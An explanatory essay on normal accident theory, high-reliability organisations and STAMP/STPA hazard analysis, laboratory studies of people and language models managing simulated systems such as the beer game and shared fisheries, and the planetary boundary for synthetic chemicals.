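Perrow's other variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take a sick lecturer's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled even though it is fairly easy to understand, since nobody can pause a flood to repair a crack.

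| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects normal accidents, which he also calls system accidents, only in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. With loose coupling, people have time to work out what is going wrong. In a linear system, people can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it.

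In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (about 2001), Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once. He was much less fatalistic than Ellul because he thought redesign often worked. For example, jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and rules about spacing and routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control.

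### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor lost its normal cooling. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes shut, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile the pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A new light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve was shut.

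Cooling water was now escaping through the valve. But the gauge the operators relied on showed the water level rising, because steam was pushing water into the tank it measured. They had been trained never to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency water. About half the core melted. More than two hours passed before someone who had just arrived worked out that the valve was open.

Perrow counts four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved the new light. The readings were accurate but misleading, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had learned to do.

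But the combination was probably foreseeable. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In early 1978 an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core. The company did not send new instructions to the plants before the accident.

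In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that this is typical, and that the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger were well known but nobody acted on them. Perrow cautions that such findings can mislead, because investigators who discover conditions A and B at a wrecked plant blame the accident on them without looking for plants that had A and B and no accident. A large plant also produces many warnings, and it is easy to pick out the one that mattered after an accident. But the warning after Davis-Besse described almost exactly what went wrong at Three Mile Island, so it doesn't seem important only in hindsight.

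### Who should decide in an emergency

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled face a dilemma about authority. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole system. But people close to the equipment also need discretion, because the system is complex and only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures.

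Three Mile Island shows why it is hard to do without either ready-made responses or fresh judgment. Fast-moving systems need ready-made responses such as the rule about not filling the tank, but that rule was wrong for this accident. The person who found the fault did so by looking at the readings afresh. Perrow found that managers and designers usually centralized control too much, and he saw no clear solution except redesign, which would make the systems somewhat less efficient. He noted that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones, but less efficient.

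### Why a second safeguard may add little

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by adding backups. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%. Now suppose there is also a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad maintenance routine, that disables both 0.5% of the time. The chance that both fail becomes

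0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51%. The plant's owners think they will lose both safeguards once in 10,000 emergencies, but they will lose both about once in 200. A third safeguard that is open to the same shared cause would only bring the figure down to 0.50%. Halving the shared cause would bring it down to 0.26%, so it is better to spend money on keeping the two safeguards separate than on buying a third.

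Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a three-engined Lockheed airliner that lost oil pressure in all its engines after leaving Miami. Mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs on all three engines. Multiplying the small probabilities of each engine losing pressure would have made this seem practically impossible, because that calculation ignores the possibility that the three failures had the same cause. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying component failure rates in this way gives people a false sense of control.

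Safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test connected with a new safety system. People may also take more risks because they trust a backup. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather relied partly on a second rubber seal behind the first, and both failed.

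Safeguards are still useful. With the shared cause included, a single safeguard would fail about 1.5% of the time, and adding the second cuts that risk by two thirds. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because backups were the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also use a less dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections or limit the damage. Lifeboats, for example, limit the damage without anyone having to predict every way a ship might sink.

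### Watching organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began asking why some organisations that do hazardous work have so few serious accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, including its grid and its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They came to call such organisations high-reliability organisations.

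The researchers relied on close observation. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use because nobody yet knew enough to ask the right questions. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following two aircraft carriers, under four captains, from training in California to the South China Sea. One of the researchers tried to arrange aircraft on the crew's model of the flight deck and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

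The researchers expected the ships to run on formal orders, but flight operations were informal. The most junior sailor on deck could stop all flights, and had a duty to do so if he saw danger. Nobody punished him for being wrong. Roberts describes a general pattern in which decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work and move to whoever knows most in an emergency. If that is right, an organisation can partly escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control.

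The crews also worked hard to catch each other's mistakes. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable. The crew must set the machinery that brakes the cable to suit each aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Each landing needed four settings, which separate teams made by hand in different compartments while up to a dozen people listened in. A mistake could therefore spoil all four settings only if it came from the control tower, which had checks of its own. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because a setting was wrong.

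This is impressive because almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months. Everyone was constantly learning one job and teaching another. One carrier lost two weeks of training to budget cuts and had to finish preparing during a difficult exercise. The researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is some evidence that the training mattered, though it comes from one ship, and the demanding exercise may also have added risks.

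Dulac and colleagues don't think any of this refutes Perrow, because they don't think the systems were complex and tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. The junior sailor also has the power only to stop things, which is usually safe on a carrier, whereas letting everyone at a chemical plant open and close valves could be dangerous. On this view, the field studies support Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling, but don't show how to run a system whose coupling can't be loosened.

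### What successful organisations can't show

Roberts acknowledges that most of this research still has a basic weakness: it starts by choosing organisations that researchers consider reliable. We would learn little from finding that nine out of ten very safe organisations train their staff constantly if nine out of ten dangerous ones did too. Successful organisations may also have habits that no longer help. Roberts retells an army story, probably apocryphal, about a gun crew in which one man always stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched. A veteran finally explained that this was how a crew member used to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had.

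It isn't even clear which organisations count as highly reliable. Roberts once proposed including any organisation that could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous plant could fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with a fatal accident every day would meet this standard. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time, and they say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

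A good record in one part of an organisation may not extend to the rest. In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The Berkeley group had studied other parts of the company, so the explosion doesn't contradict what they saw, but it shows that "high reliability" described only particular teams.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The navy had many more aircraft in 1954, and it has since adopted angled flight decks and better landing aids, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the improvement came from the crews' habits.

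The best remedy is to compare places with more of these habits to places with fewer. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe published a survey of 1,685 nurses in 125 units of 13 American hospitals. They asked how far colleagues discussed mistakes, drew on each other's expertise and looked for things that might go wrong. Units that scored higher had fewer reported medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. This is better evidence than a study of successes alone, because it includes units that did badly. But better staffing might explain both the better habits and the lower number of errors, and findings from hospital wards may not apply to reactors.

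*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no past record without a normal accident can rule out a future one. Such a record can still put an upper limit on how often to expect one. If something hasn't happened in n independent tries, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. For the *Enterprise*, this means fewer than one aircraft lost to a wrong setting per 83,000 landings. For a single reactor that has run for 30 years without a meltdown, it means only that meltdowns happen less than once every ten years. Pooling the records of many reactors can lower that limit, but the pool then includes reactors of different designs.

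### Counting leaks at refineries

Statistical tests avoid the problem of choosing only successes or only disasters. Frederick Wolf, a management researcher, wrote in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few in the 17 years since Perrow's book came out. He set out to measure how complex and tightly coupled refineries and petrochemical plants were and to test whether these properties predicted accidents. Perrow thought an earlier version of this work, by Wolf and Eli Berniker, measured both properties effectively and supported his theory.

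Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and compared the resources available to each with how often it accidentally released a reportable amount of a hazardous substance. The two were related, with a p-value of 0.01. If there were no link, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

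It is better to count chemical releases than deaths, because luck has so much influence on how many people die. In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad, but were not because the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby happened to be different. Counting only disasters would have made American plants seem well controlled.

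Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A company can reverse a budget decision much more easily than it can redesign a refinery. Perrow also blamed production pressure for many accidents, but he regarded those as ordinary, preventable failures.

That is one reason Wolf's result supports the theory only indirectly. Most leaks start with one faulty part, while Perrow's theory is about unexpected interactions between several. Refineries also differ in size, age and how carefully they report leaks, and any of these could be linked to both money and releases. Because all 70 plants belong to one industry, the comparison can't show whether the whole chart is right.

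### Are the terms too vague to test?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubted that anyone could test the theory properly. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that Perrow's concepts are so badly defined that it isn't clear which accidents the theory covers. He adds that the theory covers very few accidents, appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and is of little use for policy, and that later attempts to expand it actually replace it.

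Researchers disagree about which cases fit Perrow's theory, which illustrates the charge that it is vague. Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl among the accidents that met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow wrote that neither was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues also treated air traffic control as a challenge to the theory, while Dulac and colleagues consider air traffic control loosely coupled and so treat it as support. If people can classify a system after they have seen its safety record, no safety record can disprove the theory.

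Researchers could fix this by having several people score each system before they see its accident record, and checking whether the scores agree. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, took a step in this direction by turning the theory's idea of complexity into engineering measures for computer systems in mines.

Some of Hopkins's other criticisms are weaker. Perrow agreed that normal accidents are rare and that ordinary, preventable failures are far more common, so no one can use his theory to excuse preventable failures. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues also count Hopkins among the many readers who mistakenly thought Perrow cared only about technology and not about organisations.

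Perrow also gave specific policy advice. He wrote in his encyclopedia article that there was no engineering need to store used fuel on top of a nuclear plant, where a power failure could set it off. In 2011 a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima, and officials feared for days that the fuel pool above one of the reactors was boiling dry. The pool kept its water, but officials would not have had this worry if the fuel had been stored separately.

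Perrow also changed his mind in response to contrary evidence. Many people had feared that computers would fail around the world on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had fixed many of them beforehand. There were still failures in cash machines, traffic lights and power plants, but they didn't spread. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory applies better to single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, than to the connections between them.

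### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In a paper with Dulac and Marais, Leveson objects that Perrow and the reliability researchers both wrongly assume that something has to fail before an accident can happen. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

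Leveson (2004) argued that explaining accidents as chains of failures works well for broken parts and fairly simple systems, but not for many newer systems. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as "the engines must stay on until the craft has landed". In an industry, each level from the legislature down to the operator sets constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they hold. An accident means that this control was inadequate somewhere, whether or not any part broke.

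Dulac and colleagues apply this to Walkerton, a town in Ontario, Canada, where contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made about 2,400 ill in 2000. The province had stopped using a government laboratory to test water, and the private laboratories that took over did not have to tell the ministries when they found bacteria. Officials could still give orders about water quality, but they no longer had the information they needed to know when to do so.

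Leveson applied CAST, a version of the method for past accidents, to the Moerdijk explosion in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. The version for preventing accidents is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause that.

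The third step always uses the same four questions. Applied to the emergency cooling water at a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, they give answers such as these:

| How the action could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The core boils dry |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | Water overfills the cooling system and raises the pressure |
| Someone takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The core overheats before the water arrives |
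| Someone stops too soon or goes on too long | The core loses water again |

Last, an analyst would ask why a competent operator might stop the water too soon. One answer is that he judges how much water is in the reactor from a gauge on another part of the system. The analyst could recommend a better gauge without predicting which pump or valve would fail first. After the accident, American regulators required plants to install instruments that showed more directly whether the relief valve was open and whether the core had enough cooling.

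It is easy to find the right question once you know the answer, and a real analysis produces many questions. The evidence that STPA prevents accidents consists mostly of case studies. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google said that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging for such a small effort, but Google was judging what would have happened, and no second team used another method for comparison.

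STAMP also has a problem similar to Perrow's. After any accident, an investigator can find some constraint that nobody enforced, so no accident can count against the model. But people can test whether STPA works. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using STPA or an older method, and count the incidents over the next few years. This would be practical for software services, which have incidents often. It would take far longer for reactors, which might go decades without a meltdown under either a good method or a bad one.

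## Laboratory experiments on people and AI models managing complex systems

Researchers can watch many people run the same simulated system, because it can collapse in an afternoon without hurting anyone. The researchers also know all the system's rules and can sometimes calculate how well a good player could have done, whereas with real reactors and refineries it is often unclear whether anyone could have kept control.

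### A town and its mayors

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began building such simulations in the 1970s. The best known is Lohhausen, a fictional town that owns a watch factory. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) describes a model with more than 2,000 variables. Each student who took part governed as mayor for ten simulated years, which took about ten hours. The students heard about problems ranging from youth unemployment to a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask any question and make any decision, and the experimenters entered the decisions into the computer. The results included the town's capital, production, unemployment, housing shortage and public satisfaction.

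Many of the 48 mayors ruined the town and others ran it well, according to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog summary of Dörner's later book. Dörner's lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983) compared the best players with the worst. The best worked out what a vague aim such as a "better" town meant, changed direction only moderately between sessions, and backed up each main decision with supporting ones. The worst behaved like a repair service, dropping one complaint as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. In these simulations, some failing players threatened factory workers with execution for "sabotage", and others started missing appointments. Neither intelligence nor field of study explained who did well.

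It's hard to know how much of this behaviour caused the failures. Good and bad players asked questions in much the same way at the start, and differed only later. A mayor whose town is in trouble has more complaints to deal with, so doing badly may have caused some of the scattered behaviour.

The side effects are clearer in a smaller simulation about the Moro, a fictional people who herd cattle in a dry region. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes a player, an executive at a computer company, who had wells drilled and fought the tsetse fly, which spreads cattle disease. Both measures worked and the herds grew, but the larger herds ate the pasture bare, and famine followed. This looks like what Winner called drift, but it happened even though one person made all the decisions for the region.

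Dörner's players had to discover how the variables were connected, so they may have done badly because they didn't know enough. That explanation is much weaker when people do badly in a game whose rules fit on a page.

### The beer game

The Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed for teaching management, has four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total costs down. The players know these rules, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5 until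 the end.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analyzes the 11 games with reliable records out of 48 collected. The 44 players were MIT students and business executives. Their teams' costs were on average ten times those of a computer that used a simple ordering rule and only the information the players had. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, and stocks peaked a few weeks later at an average of 40. The discarded games tended to have slightly worse results, so performance across all 48 was probably a little worse than these averages.

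### How a delay makes a surplus

For example, a player has 12 cases of beer in stock and wants to keep it at 12. He sells four cases a week, receives four, and waits three weeks for each order to arrive. In week 1 his sales rise to eight and stay there. Each week he orders what he just sold, plus or minus whatever would bring his stock back to 12, but he forgets to count the beer already on its way.

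| Week | Beer arriving | Stock after selling 8 | New order | Stock if he counts beer on the way | New order if he counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 16 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Customers buy eight cases a week throughout. In week 3 the retailer's shelves are empty and he orders 20 cases, although 28 are already on the way. By week 7 he has 32 cases, nearly three times what he wanted. He orders nothing from week 6 to week 9, and by week 12 his shelves are empty again.

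A player who remembers the delay and expects sales to stay at eight cases a week wants 24 cases on the way and 12 in stock. In week 1 he has eight on the way and eight in stock, so he orders 20 once and then eight a week. He also runs out in week 3, because nothing he orders can arrive before week 4, when his stock returns to 12.

The forgetful player also causes problems for his supplier, who sees orders jump from four to 20 and then stop. On a team called Grizzly, the player running the factory made up about two thirds of any shortfall each week and ignored the beer already in production. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and by the time his stock reached 69 cases, the distributor wanted only about five a week. The factory player on another team, Suds, faced a bigger surge in orders but counted everything in production, so his own orders varied less than the ones he received. Sterman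 estimated that the average player took account of only about a third of the beer on the way.

Most of the players, like the operators at Moerdijk, lacked a good model of the process. Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't explain these failures, because the players could order any amount they liked.

Afterwards many players said they had felt helpless. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a steep rise and fall, and some did not believe him when he showed them the real figures. So people can sincerely feel controlled by outside forces when they are causing much of the trouble themselves, and we should be cautious about treating such feelings as evidence that technology is autonomous. But the players at the factory end did face wild swings, which their teammates had caused, and they had no way to ask them to stop.

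Sterman doubted that real managers forget their own orders. He thought the mistake was more likely in markets such as commercial construction, where each firm knows what it has started but not what its competitors have started.

### Filling fastest and being fullest

People struggle with stocks even without a delay. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. The students had all taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

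The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross, a point that can be found without calculation. The most common mistake, which 29% made, was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, which is when the store is filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a stock to rise and fall with its flow.

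Someone who reasons this way will think that any cut in the release of a long-lasting chemical must reduce the amount in the environment. Cronin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most adults made this mistake about greenhouse gases. The same mistake could lead voters to support a policy that is much too weak, even if they care about the problem and trust the measurements.

### Would better displays, motivation or training help?

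Cronin and colleagues tested several ways to make the task easier. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 and gave 271 other students a line graph, a bar chart, a table or plain text. Across the four formats, 56% correctly identified the minute when the store was fullest and 46% the minute when it was emptiest. Students given the bar chart did somewhat better than those given the line graph, with 69% against 52% on the fullest minute, but the difference could have been chance. Replacing the store with a bathtub or a pair of moving cars made no clear difference either, but with only 47 participants, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

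To test the effect of motivation, the experimenters told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% the emptiest. The experimenters marked wrong answers and let the students try again. By the sixth attempt, more than 80% had each answer right, but it is hard to say how many understood accumulation by then and how many had just eliminated wrong guesses.

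Some of the players in Sterman's beer game were executives, and earlier studies found that students and experienced managers get comparable results. The low stakes are a fairer objection to the experiment, since each player bet one dollar and a manager who might lose his job could take more care. A manager also has years to learn how one supply chain behaves, while these players had about 36 simulated weeks.

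Better information helps to some extent. In the experiments in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), every player knew how customer demand was distributed, but orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), letting players see each other's stocks reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

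Training has had mixed results in simulations like Dörner's. Dörner and Funke cite an experiment in which training improved what people knew about a system but not how well they ran it. They think that only specific feedback improves performance and that no strategy works for every kind of complex problem.

The most effective remedy may be to follow a fixed rule instead of judging each order afresh. When Sterman replaced the players with fixed rules that copied their own habits, costs fell by about 5%, only because the rules were consistent. With the computer's rule, which included all the beer on the way, costs were a tenth of the players'. The comparison was unfair because he had tuned that rule on the same pattern of demand, but accounting for the delivery delay would be sensible under almost any pattern.

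### Language models in the supply chain

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four positions in the beer game. Each model played 30 games of 25 simulated weeks, and its costs were compared with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. With no special help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model from Alibaba, had costs 77% lower. Earlier models had run up roughly twice the students' costs.

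The averages hide a lot of variation between runs that should have been the same:

| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

The models caused some of this trouble themselves. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, orders varied from run to run, and the variation grew over time and was larger nearer the factory. Long and colleagues asked Qwen for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This didn't help, which suggests that the model's answers shared the same faults. The paper mentions overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer that was already on the way, which the players in Sterman's experiment also neglected.

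Limits on what the models could do worked better. A fixed budget, which prevented panic buying, cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, though by only 3% for Qwen. Telling every position what customers were buying that week also helped all three models. However, the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its ups and downs than with the current figure alone.

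The extra training in the table's last row rewarded Qwen for low costs in simulated games and combined the experience of all four positions in one model. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, extreme orders continued. Real supply chains may be closer to this second arrangement because independent firms seldom share their accounts.

These results show that a model can manage the beer game's supply chain at lower cost than student teams, but not that it can manage supply chains in general. The game has been in use for decades, so the models' training data may include advice about it. All three models were also well behind the best models of late 2026, which might be more consistent.

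### Sharing a lake

Players in the beer game share the same goal. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, adds a conflict of interest. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the rules. Five copies of a language model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, for 12 simulated months. Each month they privately choose how much to take and then discuss it. The remaining resource grows back at a set rate. Suppose the lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. The five can then take a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they take 60, the 40 tonnes left will grow to only 80, and a second catch of 60 will leave 20.

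*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of models failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and reports that models did better in related games when researchers made them consider the future explicitly. This is encouraging because reminding models to consider the future takes little effort, but someone has to know that they need the reminder.

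*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested whether five models sharing a fishery would do better if they could propose rules and vote on them. Software enforced the rules they adopted. When fish were plentiful, being able to make rules raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the advantage disappeared, as one would expect if no fishing rule could have saved everyone.

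People also do better with rules they choose themselves. In experiments that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992, students who could not talk to each other badly overused a shared resource. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result. These games differ too much from the ones the models played to show whether people or models are better at sharing, and the students, unlike the models, had to pay to impose fines.

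## Measuring synthetic chemicals and materials in the environment

Nobody has a complete list of the synthetic chemicals that factories, farms and households release, let alone a figure comparable to the count of remaining fish that researchers always had in the simulated fisheries. So anyone who asks whether people control these chemicals must first decide what to measure.

The best-known attempt uses planetary boundaries, limits that Earth scientists proposed in 2009 for nine global processes, including climate change and the loss of ozone. Staying within the limits is meant to keep the Earth much as it has been for the past 10,000 years. One boundary covers novel entities, which are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other human-made substances new to the Earth system. It had no agreed measure until Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the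 Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, concluded that humanity had crossed it, on the grounds that production and releases were growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them.

Researchers couldn't set a limit for synthetic chemicals and materials by comparing current levels with a natural range, as climate scientists can for carbon dioxide, because these substances didn't exist before people made them. There is also no earlier episode from which to learn how much is too much.

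### Choosing what to measure

Persson and colleagues traced the path from production to harm. People make a substance, and some of it escapes, spreads, builds up and may then disturb something the planet depends on. A measure can come from any point on this path. They judged candidate measures by whether suitable data exist (feasibility), whether the measure is reliably linked to effects on the Earth system (relevance), and whether it captures the problem on a planetary scale (comprehensiveness).

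| Measure | Strength | Weakness | Figure in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals produced | Data exist and cover nearly everything | Loose link to harm | 50 times as much as in 1950 |
| Plastic produced | Data exist worldwide | Loose link to harm | Up 79% from 2000 to 2015 |
| Share of chemicals assessed | Closer link to harm | Rules and records differ between countries | About 80% of one large EU group still unassessed |
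| Plastic released | Closer link to harm | Many countries can't monitor it | About 2.4% of production escapes |
| Toxic effects in one environment | Closest link to harm | Covers only well-studied chemicals | 15 compounds account for nearly all the estimated effect in European waters |

No measure did well on all three criteria, so the researchers weighed several together. About 350,000 chemicals and mixtures were on the world market, and companies had registered nearly 70,000 of them in the previous decade. Nearly 30,000 were registered only in emerging economies, where regulators often have little capacity to manage them.

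The European Union's REACH law is one of the stricter systems. By December 2020 companies had registered over 12,000 substances that they made or imported in amounts above a tonne a year, not counting those used only to make other substances. Regulators had dealt with or were dealing with about 2,400 of them. The law had been in force for 13 years, so at that pace the rest would take about another 50. Regulators were restricting or considering restrictions on about two thirds of the 2,400. That proportion may not hold for the rest, because regulators probably started with the substances that worried them most.

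### Weighing everything people have made

The broadest measure of production is the total mass of human-made things. In 2020, Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated it at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry mass of all living things. It had been doubling about every 20 years, and people were adding some 30 billion tonnes a year. Most of it is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. The total depends heavily on what researchers count. In 2017, the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimated about 30 trillion tonnes because they included ploughed soil and other ground that people have altered.

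The estimate gives a good idea of how much people have built and will have to maintain, replace or demolish. It is poor evidence about whether people control what they have built, because the owner of a concrete bridge can inspect it, repair it or take it down. Mass is also a poor guide to harm. CFCs damaged the ozone layer even though world production peaked at roughly a million tonnes a year, about one part in 30,000 of what people now add to the total each year.

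### Does the boundary measure ignorance?

Jan Kunnas of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland thought that humanity had probably gone too far with synthetic chemicals, but that nobody had shown where the limit was. In *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"* (2022), Kunnas objected that a backlog of untested chemicals marks "a societal boundary", because the backlog depends on how fast people can test chemicals.

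Kunnas is right that the backlog of untested chemicals doesn't measure harm. If regulators hired thousands of toxicologists, cleared the backlog in a year and found nothing that needed restricting, the share of untested chemicals would drop to zero, but the environment would contain exactly what it did before. If industry halved its releases of the worst pollutants while launching a thousand harmless but untested dyes, the share would rise even though there was less harm.

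But the backlog matters for control, because people can't correct effects they haven't looked for. The 2022 figures are therefore good evidence that people don't control synthetic chemicals as a whole, though they are weak evidence about how much damage the chemicals are doing.

Some dangers could go unnoticed even if the backlog were cleared. CFCs were non-toxic and non-flammable, and would have passed most safety tests. Kunnas points out that companies had sold them for about 40 years before Mario Molina and Frank Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Regulators had also approved the painkiller diclofenac, which then killed most of South Asia's vultures when they ate the carcasses of treated cattle.

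Regulators have often presumed chemicals safe until someone proves otherwise, as Van Dijk, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *From Ambition to Action*, and this is partly why the backlog persists. Kunnas wanted a moratorium on new chemicals until regulators had cleared the backlog. That would stop the backlog growing, but it would also keep out new substitutes for chemicals known to be harmful.

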